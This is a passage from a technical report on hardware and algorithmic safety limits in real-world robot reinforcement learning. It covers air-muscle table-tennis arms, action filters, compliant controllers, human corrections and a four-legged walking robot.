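The rebound formula also shows why a reward for ball speed is a reward for racket speed. Measured at right angles to the racket, and counting speeds toward the opponent as positive, it is

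v_out = v_racket + e(v_racket − v_in)

where e describes how bouncy the racket is. Tobuschat, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient Online Learning of Ball Placement in Robot Table Tennis*, used a value of 0.75 for an air-muscle arm. If the ball arrives at 4 metres per second, v_in is −4 and the formula becomes v_out = 1.75·v_racket + 3. A return at 5 metres per second then needs a racket speed of only 1.1, while a smash at 12 needs 5.1. Each extra metre per second at the racket adds 1.75 to the ball.

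Guist, Schneider and colleagues (2023) explain in *Hindsight States* that hybrid training only works for tasks where the virtual object should have almost no effect on the real robot. A table-tennis ball qualifies because it weighs only 2.7 grams and would barely slow the racket. A heavy box does not, because a virtual box would put no load on the real arm.

This also limits what we can conclude about safety from the experiment. The arm had to withstand the forces from its own muscles and moving mass, but not collisions with heavy objects, which are one of the main ways robots break when they learn to handle things.

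### What the arm learned

Each experiment ran for 1.5 million steps, or about 14 hours. The policy controlled the arm for a little over four hours, and most of the rest went into moving the arm back to its starting position. The software updated the policy 183 times in each experiment, about once every 85 strokes. Büchler and colleagues then tested the two final policies with real balls.

| | Return | Smash |
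|---|---|---|
| Training strokes | 15,676 | 15,161 |
| Real balls in the test | 107 | 128 |
| Balls hit | 96% | 77% |
| Balls returned to the other side | 75% or 77% | 29% |
| Average top speed of the ball after the hit | 5 m/s | 12 m/s |

The 2020 preprint gives the return rate as 77% in the text and 75% in a table, a difference of two balls out of 107. It also swaps the two experiments' training times, 14 hours 10 minutes and 14 hours 18 minutes, between passages. In the abstract of the 2022 journal version, Büchler and colleagues repeat the two ball speeds but give no return rates or training times. They also drop the phrase "without safety constraints in the algorithm", although they still describe the learning as fail-safe.

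None of these discrepancies affects the main result. A policy that began with random pressure changes learned to hit nearly every ball without first practising on a real one. Its smashes reached the 10 metres per second that Büchler and colleagues cite as the threshold for a smash in human play.

The smashes were also inaccurate. Only about 38% of the balls that the racket hit reached the other side, compared with about 78% in the return experiment. Some inaccuracy is unavoidable, because a small error in the racket's angle sends a fast ball farther off target. The reward probably contributed too, since it favored speed even when the ball missed the table.

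In one recorded stroke from the return experiment, both muscles in the first joint crossed their entire pressure range several times in about a second. Roughly 0.3 seconds before the hit, the policy commanded the same full step that the builders had used to look for the arm's most violent motion. The policy learned to do this by trial and error, in training that rewarded accurate returns but not speed.

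It also learned to prepare. The arm first drew the racket back and then struck, although the reward had no term for a backswing.

### More practice from each stroke

If each stroke wears the arm a little, a method that needs fewer strokes also protects the arm. In *Hindsight States*, Guist and colleagues used the virtual ball to get more training data from each stroke. The real arm swings once, and the software compares that swing with 20 recorded balls. A swing that missed its own ball may have worked well for another, and the software can add that success to the training data without moving the arm again.

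Using all the extra data could distort the learning, because the policy chose its actions in response to a different ball, so the software kept at most three successful extra strokes from each swing. The reward, which again had no safety term, was 1 if the ball landed within 40 cm of the target and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm was *soft actor-critic*, a model-free method that can reuse old trials.

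On a newer version of the arm, 15,000 strokes took about 24 hours. The success rate reached 34.5% with ordinary training and 44.7% with the extra balls. With the extra balls, the policy needed about 3,000 strokes to match the best result of ordinary training, which took 8,000 strokes to reach. At the same pace, that is about 5 hours on the arm instead of nearly 13. Each result comes from a single run on the real robot, but ten simulated runs of each method showed a similar advantage for the extra balls.

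The policy sent 25 commands a second because this gave much better results than 100. Fewer commands also mean fewer abrupt changes for the hardware to absorb. The experiment adds 30,000 strokes without a safety penalty, but Guist and colleagues did not report the arm's condition afterwards.

### A faster arm pushed against its limits

In 2024, Guist and colleagues repeated the smash experiment on PAMY2, the sturdier arm with less friction. They kept the learning settings that Büchler and colleagues had tuned for the old arm, so that any improvement would come mainly from the hardware. The racket reached 12 metres per second. Compared with the old arm, PAMY2 hit the ball more often, landed it closer to the target and roughly doubled its speed.

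Guist and colleagues report that real balls also left the racket at about 20 metres per second, which they compare to the speed of professional players. However, Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues write in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) that the 2024 evaluation used only virtual balls. Several people worked on both papers. The most likely explanation is that the hit rates and landing distances come from virtual balls, and that a smaller test with real ones confirmed the speed. If so, nobody has published how accurately PAMY2 smashes real balls.

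During training, the policy often drove the arm toward its joint limits, because moving the second joint along its limit before the strike produced a harder hit. Guist and colleagues thought this would shorten the life of the arm, so they changed the reward to include a small penalty for reaching the limits. They write that the arm needed no other safety measures.

They do not explain why the pressure ranges failed to keep the joint away from the stop. One possible reason is that the new arm had less friction to slow it down. In the simplified joint described earlier, with a range of 1 to 3 bar, a full step ended just short of the stop because the overshoot was only 40% of the starting distance. If less friction raised the overshoot to 60%, the same step would take the joint to 1.1 and it would hit the stop. A pressure range that is safe on one arm may therefore be too wide on an arm with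 less friction. Guist and colleagues also say that PAMY2 responds more strongly to fast commands, which would reduce the margin further.

The penalty is a safety term under the definition in this report's opening section, so the 2024 robot learned with an algorithmic constraint. The 2020 robot learned without one, but the later penalty narrows what we can conclude about this kind of robot. The muscles and pressure ranges seem to have prevented sudden damage on both arms. On the faster arm, they did not stop the policy from using the joint limits in a way that the builders expected to cause wear.

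One reasonable defense of the original claim is that the arm survived long enough for its builders to notice the habit and correct it, whereas a rigid arm might have broken at the first hard contact with its stop. On this account, the hardware gives people time to improve the reward, which is a more modest role than replacing safety terms altogether.

A penalty also does not guarantee that the policy will stop moving along the limit. Suppose that doing so adds 2 metres per second to a ball whose landing score is 0.6. The smash reward rises by 1.2, so any penalty smaller than 1.2 still leaves the policy with a higher total reward. Guist and colleagues publish neither the formula nor the size of their penalty, so it is hard to tell how much the final stroke depends on it. They also did not compare wear with and without the penalty.

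### How much 30,837 strokes can prove

Büchler and colleagues offer evidence that the first arm was robust. They ended training because the policy had stopped improving, not because of hardware problems. The joints stayed within their limits throughout, even when the policy was random. At the end, the arm was still accurate enough to return most of the real balls.

They did not publish a log of inspections, repairs or worn parts. A cord can fray for thousands of strokes before it snaps, and a policy that is still learning may adapt to the fraying without anyone noticing. The 25-day test of PAMY2 checked for wear, but it used random commands and a different arm.

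The two experiments also lack a motor-driven arm as a control. Büchler and colleagues write that the same commands would "presumably" damage such an arm of similar size or at least wear it severely, which is likely given how quickly the commands change. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where most of these researchers worked, has listed comparing its muscular arms with a motor-driven Barrett WAM as one of its aims.

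Even if a motor-driven arm broke, the comparison would not show which feature had protected the air-muscle arm, such as its low weight, the give in its muscles, its pressure ranges or the use of pressure changes as actions. In a cheaper experiment, researchers could keep the same arm and vary one of these features at a time. For example, they could replay recorded strokes with slightly wider pressure ranges and measure how close each joint comes to its stop.

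Suppose, for the sake of argument, that none of the 30,837 training strokes caused any damage. A standard calculation, the *rule of three*, then gives an upper limit for the risk. If each stroke has the same independent probability p of causing damage, the chance of n strokes without damage is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest risk that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

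(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p this is very nearly

p = 3/n

With 30,837 strokes, p is about 0.000097, or roughly 1 in 10,000.

A training run contains about 15,000 strokes, so even at a risk p of 3/30,837 per stroke, the chance of at least one damaging stroke in a run would be 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 77%. The data therefore don't rule out that most runs would damage the arm. The true risk may be much lower, but two runs are too few to show that.

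The strokes were not independent either, because wear makes each one depend on all those before it. If a cord snaps after 40,000 strokes, the first 30,837 will show no sign of the coming failure.

Successive strokes also resemble each other because they come from the same policy, so they are not fully independent evidence. If every stroke from one version of the policy were equally harmless or harmful, the sample would effectively be 366 policy versions rather than 30,837 strokes, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1 in 122 versions. Real strokes from one version are partly independent, because the noise and the ball change each time. However, successive versions also resemble each other, which further reduces the independent evidence.

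The algorithm and its settings were almost the same on the new arm, PAMY2, as on the old one, but the policy learned a stroke that ran along a joint limit. No one could have predicted this from the thousands of safe strokes on the old arm.

The 2020 experiments are still strong evidence that unconstrained learning at this speed is possible, because the policy used sudden, full-range commands for hours and the arm kept working. They are much weaker evidence about how often the arm would fail, or whether another air-muscle robot would do as well.

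### What later work on these arms chose to do

Later researchers have trained the same kind of arm with much less trial and error. Tobuschat and colleagues taught one to land the ball within 25 cm of a target on the table after about two to five attempts. Between strokes, their method changes only the angles of the first and fourth joints at the moment of contact. An existing controller moves the arm to those angles, and a model of the rebound and the ball's flight estimates how changing each angle would move the landing point.

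This is a much easier problem than learning to control eight pressures from scratch. The first joint always reaches the ball at about 344° per second, so the method does not search for a faster stroke. The software also enforces an explicit safety limit. If an update would take the first joint beyond 90° or the fourth beyond 45° in either direction, it moves the angle back to the nearest allowed value.

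In 2026, Schneider and colleagues trained a table-tennis policy for PAMY2 entirely in simulation. They first recorded about 1.4 hours of motion on the real arm and used the recordings to build a model of the muscles and cords. The policy returned 96 of 100 real balls. Guist and colleagues had used a stricter measure, which required the ball to land within 68.5 cm of the target. By that measure, the simulation-trained policy did about as well as the one trained on the real arm.

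This weakens one of the original reasons for exploring on the hardware, which was that nobody could simulate the muscles well enough. But it does not yet replace the smash experiments. The 2026 reward was for hitting the ball and landing it near the target, with no bonus for speed. Whether a policy trained in simulation could smash at 20 metres per second remains untested.

Schneider and colleagues also noticed that PAMY2 changes slowly with use, even without visible damage. Its cords stretch, parts wear and the 3D-printed pieces deform slightly, so the researchers have to record new data and update their model from time to time.

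Schneider and colleagues were more cautious than the earlier teams at every stage. Their reward penalizes large changes in the command and closeness to the joint limits. While recording motion on the real arm, they set the pressure ranges to keep it away from its limits and added a soft speed limit of 200° to 400° per second, depending on the joint, whereas the first arm had reached about 1,500° per second. When a joint moved too fast, the software divided each change in the command by ten until the speed fell below 80% of the limit. They do not indicate that PAMY2 had broken without these rules. They had less need to risk omitting them, because their policy could make its mistakes in simulation.

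## Limits placed between the policy and the motors

An ordinary robot arm has motors and gears at its joints, but no opposing muscle that pulls harder as a joint nears its stop. Engineers protect such arms with limits in the motor drives and in the software between the policy and the motors. According to Büchler and colleagues, the usual ones are collision checks, caps on joint speed and acceleration, a halt before the joint limit, and filters that smooth noisy commands. They add that in table tennis, earlier teams also had their robots imitate human strokes, choose among safe demonstrations, or keep acceleration as low as possible. None of these limits prevents every kind of damage, and most slow the robot down.

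### Caps on torque, position and speed

A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so a cap on one is a cap on the other. The cap keeps the motor from pulling harder than its gears can bear. It does much less about impacts, because the motor adds energy during the whole approach. Suppose a motor turns a joint with constant torque τ through 90°, and the joint then meets a stop that yields by 1°. Leaving out friction, the stop has to absorb within 1° all the work that the motor does over 91°:

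τ_stop × 1° = τ × 91°

The average torque at the stop is 91 times the cap. Halving the cap halves the impact, so the ratio stays the same. A torque cap also doesn't prevent slow overload, which overheated a stalled knee motor on the Open Ant, or rapid reversals, which wore the tendons of Raffin's robot neck.

With a bound on the joint angle, the software stops the joint before it reaches its mechanical stop, provided braking starts early enough. By the earlier stopping formula, a joint that can brake at α must be moving slower than √(2αθ) when it is an angle θ from its stop. With braking of 2,800° per second squared, a tenth of the air-muscle arm's peak acceleration, a joint 10° from its stop must be moving slower than about 237° per second. A fixed 10° margin is therefore enough only for a slow arm. Workspace bounds similarly confine the hand to a box around the task, but the elbow can still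 leave the box, and the hand can still damage a fragile socket inside it.

A cap on speed reduces both the stopping distance and the force of a collision, but it also applies when the arm is far from any obstacle, which is where a table-tennis robot needs the speed. A cap on acceleration reduces the internal forces that snap cables and strip gears. If it also covers braking, the joint needs more distance to brake and is more likely to hit its mechanical stop, unless the speed limit is lowered too.

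An emergency stop depends on someone pressing it. People take roughly a fifth of a second to react, and in that time a joint moving at 1,500° per second would turn 300°, while one moving at 30° per second would turn 6°. A stop button is therefore useful against problems that build slowly, such as a growing oscillation or a visitor walking toward the robot. Automatic collision detection reacts faster, but usually only after contact has begun.

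### Action filters and three objections to them

None of these caps smooths exploration noise. A *low-pass filter* does, by letting slow changes in a command through and weakening fast ones. The simplest version blends each new action with the previous output:

yₜ = βyₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)aₜ

Here aₜ is the policy's action, yₜ is the command that reaches the motor, and β is between 0 and 1. This reduces the standard deviation of independent noise from σ to σ√((1 − β)/(1 + β)). The table uses the elbow from the opening example, with noise of 2° and 100 commands a second.

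| β | Noise after the filter | Typical change between commands | Time to complete 90% of a sudden step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no filter) | 2.0° | 2.8° | 0.01 s |
| 0.5 | 1.2° | 1.2° | 0.04 s |
| 0.8 | 0.7° | 0.4° | 0.11 s |
| 0.95 | 0.3° | 0.1° | 0.45 s |

Büchler and colleagues believe a motor-driven arm would need such a filter to learn fast motions safely. They give three reasons for preferring not to use one.

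A filter's output depends on its previous output, which the policy does not receive. With β at 0.8, a command of 10° produces 2° if the last output was 0°, and 10° if the last output was 10°. The same action in the same observed state can then have different results, which breaks the assumption behind most reinforcement learning that the current state contains everything relevant. The remedy, as the table-tennis researchers say, is to add the filter's last output to the state. This simple filter adds one number per command, so their policy would receive 30 numbers instead of 22, which seems manageable. Their own arm also has a hidden memory, since each action changes a target pressure and the policy receives only the measured pressures, but the policy still learned to return most balls.

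A stronger objection is that the filter is hard to tune. Too much smoothing slows the arm, and too little may leave it unprotected in some postures. At β = 0.95, a sudden command takes almost half of a one-second stroke to take effect. Heavy smoothing isn't always safer, because it delays commands to brake as much as commands to accelerate. A filter of any strength also eventually passes on a constant command in full, so it cannot keep a joint from reaching its stop.

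Another objection, that smoothing the policy's random output defeats the purpose of making it random, is only partly right. At β = 0.8 the filter cuts the noise to a third, but the engineer can triple σ to 6° to restore the original 2°. Successive commands then typically differ by about 1.3°, compared with 2.8° without the filter. The robot explores just as widely but changes direction less often. It does lose the chance to discover very abrupt commands, which may matter for a smash.

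The air-muscle arm learned to smash even though its slow valves smooth sudden commands more than a filter with β = 0.8 would. A mild software filter might therefore have hindered it only slightly, although nobody has compared the arm's learning with and without one.

### Smoother noise instead of a filter

Raffin, Kober and Stulp change the noise itself. In their *state-dependent exploration*, the software draws a set of random weights θ, keeps them for several steps and computes the offset from the state:

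ε = θ·z(s)

where z(s) stands for features that the policy network has already computed from the state s. Until the next draw, the same state always receives the same offset, so the offset changes only as fast as the robot moves. If the only feature were the elbow angle and θ were 0.05, the offset would be 2.00° at 40° and 2.05° at 41°.

This needs no separate filter and doesn't smooth the policy's own commands. The software still has to redraw the weights from time to time, which causes a jump, and someone has to choose how often. Smooth noise also doesn't limit where the arm goes. Like "red" noise, an offset that keeps pointing the same way can push a joint into its stop.

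### Mapping every action to a permitted motion

*Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning* (Kiemel, 2024), a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, redefines the robot's actions. At each decision, the software calculates an upper and a lower trajectory for each joint, which are the extremes of what the joint can do next within its limits on position, velocity, acceleration and *jerk* (the rate at which acceleration changes). Every possible action corresponds to a trajectory between these two.

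A simplified joint without a jerk limit shows the idea. It has a stop at 90°, can speed up or brake at 1,000° per second squared, and receives a new action every twentieth of a second. At 60° it is moving toward the stop at 200° per second. It needs 200²/2,000 = 20° to brake, and there are 30° left. If it coasts until the next decision, it will be at 70° and can just stop in time. Coasting is therefore the upper extreme, and full braking is the lower one. An action between −1 and +1 selects an acceleration between them:

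| Action | Far from the stop, at low speed | At 60°, moving at 200° per second |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1,000 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −500 |
| −1 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

If the joint does coast to 70°, the range shrinks to a single choice and every action means full braking.

Limiting jerk makes the calculation stricter because braking then takes time to build up. If the deceleration can grow by only 10,000° per second squared each second, it takes a tenth of a second to reach 1,000° per second squared. The joint would need about 30° to stop instead of 20°, and somewhat more to ease off the braking at the end, so it could no longer coast at 60° and still stop in time.

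This mapping avoids many of the objections to filters. It depends on the joint's position, speed and acceleration, all of which the policy can receive as inputs, so it needs no hidden memory. Different actions still produce different motions until only one motion is possible within the joint's limits. A plain clip gives every command beyond the limit the same effect, so the policy can't learn from the differences between those commands. The mapping also has no smoothing constant to tune, though someone still has to know the joint's true limits.

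Kiemel tested the approach on simulated industrial robots and humanoids and ran it in real time on a real industrial arm. The guarantee covers the planned motion, so it depends on the motors following the plan closely. An air-muscle arm whose response drifts during the day would be a poor match. Limits on motion also don't limit how hard the hand presses when it touches something. The thesis handles collisions separately with a shield, which simulates motions in advance and replaces risky actions.

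### Learning three numbers per stroke

Another way to avoid jerky commands is to have the policy make fewer decisions. In *Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Table Tennis*, Tebbe, Krauch and colleagues (2020) taught a motor-driven KUKA industrial arm to return balls, many of them from human players. Cameras track the ball, and software predicts its position, velocity and spin when it reaches the racket. The policy then chooses only three numbers: two racket angles, one within 20° of neutral and the other within 30°, and a forward racket speed between 0 and 2 metres per second. A motion-planning library called Reflexxes computes the arm's path to that point.

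An episode therefore contains a single action. Exploration noise varies the action from one stroke to the next but does not shake the motors during a stroke, because the planner turns each action into a continuous motion. Tebbe and colleagues were still cautious about the range of actions, since some combinations of values would require postures that the arm could not reach, or could not reach in time. They began each experiment with 30 strokes that added small random changes to a stroke they had already tested. After that, the learned actions stayed feasible "in most cases".

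Each experiment lasted 200 balls. The results are for the last 50.

| Exercise | Balls returned | Average distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Serves from a person | 100% | 14 cm |
| Rally along the middle of the table | 96% | 27 cm |
| Rally with the person alternating sides | 88% | 33 cm |
| Rally with both players alternating sides | 92% | 39 cm |
| Ball machine, fixed placement | 98% | 12 cm |
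| Ball machine, varied placement | 88% | 21 cm |

The robot repeated one fixed stroke 200 times against identical serves from the machine, as a test of how much of the error was noise. The landing points still deviated by about 12 cm on average. With fixed placement, the policy had therefore come about as close to the target as the equipment allowed.

A comparison of the KUKA with other robots lists an error of 77 cm for the air-muscle arm. The KUKA was more accurate and needed 200 balls instead of more than 15,000, but unlike the air-muscle arm, it started with a working controller and planner. The planner protected the hardware by smoothing each stroke and reducing the number of strokes the arm had to make.

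The KUKA achieved its accuracy at a limited speed. By the rebound formula used earlier, a ball that arrives at 4 metres per second and meets a racket moving at 2 metres per second leaves at about 6.5 metres per second. Even a perfectly elastic racket would return it at only 8, short of the 10 metres per second that counts as a smash. The experiment shows that a motor-driven arm can learn table tennis with no safety term in its reward, but not that such an arm could have learned to smash.

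### Capping the force of contact

An arm that plugs in a connector moves slowly but has to press against things, and a target a few millimetres too deep can bend a pin. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, published a software package for this kind of learning on real robots. Its policy sends a target position for the hand ten times a second. A *compliant controller* then pulls the hand toward the target 1,000 times a second, as if a spring and a damper connected them:

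F = k·e + d·ė + F_ff + F_cor

Here e is the gap between the hand and the target, and ė is how fast that gap changes. The constants k and d set the stiffness and damping. F_ff is any force added in advance, and F_cor compensates for forces caused by the arm's own rotation.

With a spring stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a target 10 cm inside a tabletop would make the hand press with 200 newtons. Franka, the maker of the arm, uses that stiffness in a code example. A softer spring would press less but place the hand less accurately. The SERL controller keeps the spring stiff and instead limits the distance between the target and the hand. If that limit is Δ and the stiffness is k, the spring force is at most k·Δ, so a limit of 1 cm gives at most 20 newtons. In ROS's *test.py*, an example script for this controller, the limit is 5 mm, which would give at most 10 newtons at the same stiffness.

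The full bound includes the damper:

F_max = k·Δ + 2d·Δ·f

where f is the number of control steps per second. The second term covers the case where the gap flips from −Δ to +Δ within a single step. With an assumed damping of 50 newton-seconds per metre and a Δ of 1 cm, it comes to 1,000 newtons, which swamps the first term. Such a flip would require the hand and the target to move relative to each other at 20 metres per second, so this worst case is remote. During a steady push the gap hardly changes, and 20 newtons is the relevant figure. The bound leaves out F_ff and F_cor.

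It also doesn't include the momentum of a moving hand. The collision formula from the air-muscle arm, F = v√(km), gives the force of an impact. A hand with an effective mass of 2 kg, moving at half a metre per second, hits a surface with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre with a force of about 112 newtons. The clip limits how hard the arm keeps pressing after the impact.

Clipping the policy's own actions, which might seem simpler, could make the robot very slow. Luo and colleagues point out that delicate parts may need a Δ measured in micrometres. At 10 micrometres per action and ten actions a second, a 10 cm approach would take 17 minutes. The fast controller can move the clipped target forward 100 times between two actions, which reduces the approach to about ten seconds if the hand keeps up. Luo and colleagues also considered a force sensor, but such sensors are noisy and hard to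 calibrate, and a force threshold alone does not determine what the robot should do once the force reaches it.

With this controller and 20 human demonstrations per task, a Franka arm took 20 minutes to learn to insert a circuit-board connector, 31 minutes to learn to route a cable, and 105 minutes to learn to move an object between two bins and back. Each policy succeeded in all 100 test trials. Researchers at the University of Washington used the package to train their own arm to insert a peg. Training took 19 minutes, and the arm also succeeded in all 100 trials. Luo and colleagues call the clip crucial, but they support this with a recording of the arm pushing against a hard surface rather than a training run without the clip.

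The fruit-picking robot in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Fruit Harvesting* (2025) uses the same controller, and CRISP_PY's *Available controllers* includes a similar clipped controller for a newer Franka arm.

The clip would be a poor fit for table tennis. A 20-newton pull accelerates an effective mass of 2 kg at 10 metres per second squared, a twentieth of what the air-muscle arm reached. At that rate, a racket would need more than 7 metres to reach 12 metres per second.

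### When a person takes over

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, which adds human corrections to SERL. A person watches the robot learn and can take control at any moment with a 3D mouse, replacing the policy's commands until the robot is back on course.

The software stores these corrections in two memories, one for demonstrations and one for everything that happens during training. The policy's own actions go only into the second. Each training batch draws equally from both, so the corrections have an influence out of proportion to their number. Luo and colleagues recommend short, specific corrections. If a person repeatedly takes over for a long stretch and finishes the task, the learner overestimates how promising the earlier states were, and training can become unstable.

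The final policies succeeded in every test trial on every task, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. Fitting a timing belt with two arms took six. Most tasks had 100 test trials, so a failure rate of up to about 3% remains plausible. For three tasks, they also trained with less human help:

| Task | No demonstrations or corrections | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Full method |
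|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Without human help, the robot learned none of the three tasks, so the help did far more than prevent accidents. People corrected the robot both to get it out of dangerous positions and to free it when it had stopped making progress. The published intervention rate combines the two kinds of correction, so readers cannot tell from it how often a person prevented damage. The computer booted after the robot had assembled its motherboard, so the parts passed at least one demanding test.

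Flipping the object needed no human corrections, and Luo and colleagues describe human takeover as difficult and undesirable in that task. They ruled out takeover for another fast task, in which the arm uses a whip to knock one block out of a Jenga tower. In both tasks, the policy accelerates the hand by commanding forces on it directly. Clipping the target position does not limit those forces, so the fast tasks have neither the spring limit nor timely human help. They would need a separate cap on the commanded force.

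Human correction remains common in newer work. The UR5e arm in *ReF-HIL* (2026) learned five manipulation tasks, each from 20 demonstrations and corrections made with the same kind of mouse. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes several projects that use human-in-the-loop learning to refine vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

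### Geometric rules in place of the person

A person who has to watch every trial gets tired and costs money. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the person with rules based on the path of a single demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL, works as follows:

1. A window slides along the demonstrated path as the episode proceeds. If the hand is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, the software moves it to within 5 mm of that point.
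2. The software skips this correction if it would pull the hand backwards along the path.
3. If the hand makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, the software moves it to a safe recovery point and replays the part of the demonstration that leads into contact.
4. Once the policy completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the software switches the corrections off for good.

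The hand also has to stay inside a small box. When inserting a plug, it can move up to 3 cm to either side of its starting point and tilt by about half a degree.

The arms learned six tasks, including inserting a USB connector, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer. After 8 to 45 minutes of training, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 trials of each task. Ordinary SERL, with 20 demonstrations and the same training time, succeeded in 20 of 50 trials on the USB task, 6 on another task and none on the other four. AutoSERL reached a perfect score faster than HIL-SERL on three tasks, equally fast on two and slightly slower on one.

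Safeguards can hurt performance. When Liu and colleagues removed the recovery rule but kept the sliding window, the robot did worse than with ordinary SERL, because the window sometimes guided it into positions where it was about to get stuck. When the corrections stayed on throughout training, performance on the drawer task peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined.

The rules have no model of the obstacles. They keep the arm away from obstacles only because the demonstrator avoided them, and the exception for backward corrections lets the hand be more than 2 cm off the path without triggering the rule. Liu and colleagues measured success and training time but not collisions or damage, and they acknowledge that one demonstration is not enough for tasks that can go wrong in many ways.

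### Which limits are algorithmic constraints

The earlier test classifies most of these limits by whether they would remain if a person, rather than the policy, controlled the robot.

| Limit | Algorithmic constraint? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on torque, current, speed and acceleration in the drives | No | They apply to any command |
| Joint bounds, workspace bounds and emergency stops | No | An operator would keep them |
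| Low-pass filter on the policy's actions | Yes | It is there to smooth exploration noise |
| State-dependent exploration | No | It changes how the robot explores but forbids nothing |
| Kiemel's mapping | Doubtful | A joystick could use it, but it redefines every action to keep it safe |
| Stroke planner on the KUKA arm | No | It also plans strokes that people choose |
| SERL's clipped target | No | It also limits a person steering with the mouse |
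| Human corrections | No | The protection comes from a person |
| AutoSERL's geometric rules | Yes | They replace the policy's actions during learning |

A limit's category can depend on its purpose. A speed cap is a motor limit if it protects the gears in every use of the robot, but an action filter if it applies only while the policy explores. Purpose also matters when classifying penalties in the reward. In its grasping tasks, HIL-SERL subtracts a little reward each time the policy uses the gripper. This may reduce wear somewhat, but the penalty is meant to stop the policy from opening and closing the gripper unnecessarily, so it is hard to call it a safety penalty.

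By this count, the KUKA arm learned table tennis and SERL's arm learned to insert connectors, both without safety rules in the learning algorithm. Robots can therefore learn without such rules even if they don't have air muscles. The advantage of air muscles is at high speed, which the KUKA's action range and SERL's clip both prevent.

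## Legged robots built to survive falls and wear

An arm bolted to a table can hit its stops, itself or nearby objects, but a walking robot can also fall over. Limits on its motors do little to prevent falls, because it can lose its balance with every joint well within range. It will fall repeatedly until it learns to balance. Researchers training robots to walk on real hardware have therefore made them light and easy to repair, put foam under them or hung them from a support. The Open Ant, mentioned earlier for its overheated knee motor, is a small, cheap example.

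### A walking task without resets

Researchers often test learning algorithms on the Gymnasium Ant, a simulated four-legged creature. Lupu and colleagues built a physical version at a third of the size. It stands about 25 cm tall, weighs 1.2 kg and has two motors in each leg. The body and legs are 3D-printed, the motor gears are metal, and the legs cannot hit each other or the body. It runs on wall power, so a run doesn't have to stop for a flat battery. The parts cost about $2,200, or about $500 for a "Lite" version with plastic-geared motors.

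The simulated ant walks away from its starting point until the software puts it back. On a real floor, a person would have to carry it, so Lupu and colleagues made the robot walk back and forth instead. An overhead camera tracks its position p, and the reward at each step is

rₜ = (pₜ − pₜ₋₁) · u

where u is an arrow of length 1 that points in the desired direction. A 2 cm movement at 60° to the arrow earns 1 cm. Once the robot leaves a circle with a radius of 30 cm, the software turns the arrow to point back through the centre. The task has no episodes, and the reward has no term for falls, torque or jerky motion.

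A run can also continue after the robot lands upside down, because the robot can walk on its back if its knees can use their full range of 70° in each direction. Lupu and colleagues considered building a humanoid but decided against it because people would have had to keep resetting it.

### Two algorithms on the same robot

SARSA(λ), the simpler of the two algorithms they tried, chooses from a short list of actions. Lupu and colleagues gave it eight ready-made movements, each half a second long, in which the hips turn steadily while the knees lift the legs or push them into the floor. For each movement a in state s, the software keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow. After the movement, it computes the error in that estimate:

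δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and the next movement. If the old estimate was 10, the movement earned 1 and the next estimate is 11, then δ is about 2 with their γ of 0.998, and the software raises the old estimate. The λ in the name determines how much of the correction also goes to earlier movements. At their setting of 0.964, that share halves about every 18 movements back, or nine seconds.

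The software usually picks the movement with the highest estimate, but about a quarter of the time it picks one at random. Roughly 2,400 of the 9,600 choices in an 80-minute trial are therefore random. Each choice produces half a second of smooth motion, so the motors don't shake as they would if new random noise were added to every command. In all five trials, the robot learned within about an hour to walk at 2 to 4 cm per second, which means it takes at least four seconds to travel its own body width.

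The other algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), which Guist and colleagues had used for table tennis. On this robot, it sets the target angles of all eight joints about eight times a second. SAC starts by collecting data with purely random commands. The software that Lupu and colleagues adapted sends 5,000 of them by default, which would take ten minutes. They cut this to 2,000, or four minutes, partly because random actions could damage the hardware, and found that the robot performed about as well.

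For SAC, they also confined each knee to a 20° range offset by 50° from its neutral angle, and each hip to a 45° range centred on neutral. It is hard to say whether this is a motor limit or an algorithmic constraint. A person steering the robot would want the full range, which suggests that the narrower one belongs to the learning software. But the legs can't collide even at full range, so the restriction may have been mainly a way to reduce the number of motions the policy had to search. One drawback is that a robot that lands on its back needs the full knee range to keep walking.

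SAC ran for five 80-minute trials on each version of the robot, and every trial ended with stable walking. With SAC, the robot moved around more than with SARSA(λ) and caught its legs in the power and data cables more often. Each time, the experimenter paused the run, untangled the robot and put it back in the circle. Lupu and colleagues mark these interventions on a graph but give no total. They suggest retractable cables or rotating connectors to prevent tangling.

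### What broke on the Open Ant

Much of the robot's sturdiness came from fixing whatever broke during development.

| What failed | Likely cause | What the builders did |
|---|---|---|
| Foot tips wore away | Repeated impacts | Printed rubbery "socks" |
| Hip cover broke | Stress from walking | Strengthened the connection |
| Leg shell broke | A person overloaded it by hand | Added internal ribs |
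| Leg housing cracked | Accumulated stress | Strengthened the connection |
| Outer shell cracked | Probably loose screws | Tightened the screws |
| Motor in the Lite version wore out | Plastic gears and excess thread glue | Offered metal-geared motors in the main version |
| Power plug lost contact | Vibration | Wired the power straight to the board |

The power fault was hard to find because it showed up as brief losses of communication with the motors. The builders had to use an oscilloscope to discover that the supply voltage dipped each time. Limiting the policy's actions would not have fixed the plug, although gentler motion might have shaken it less.

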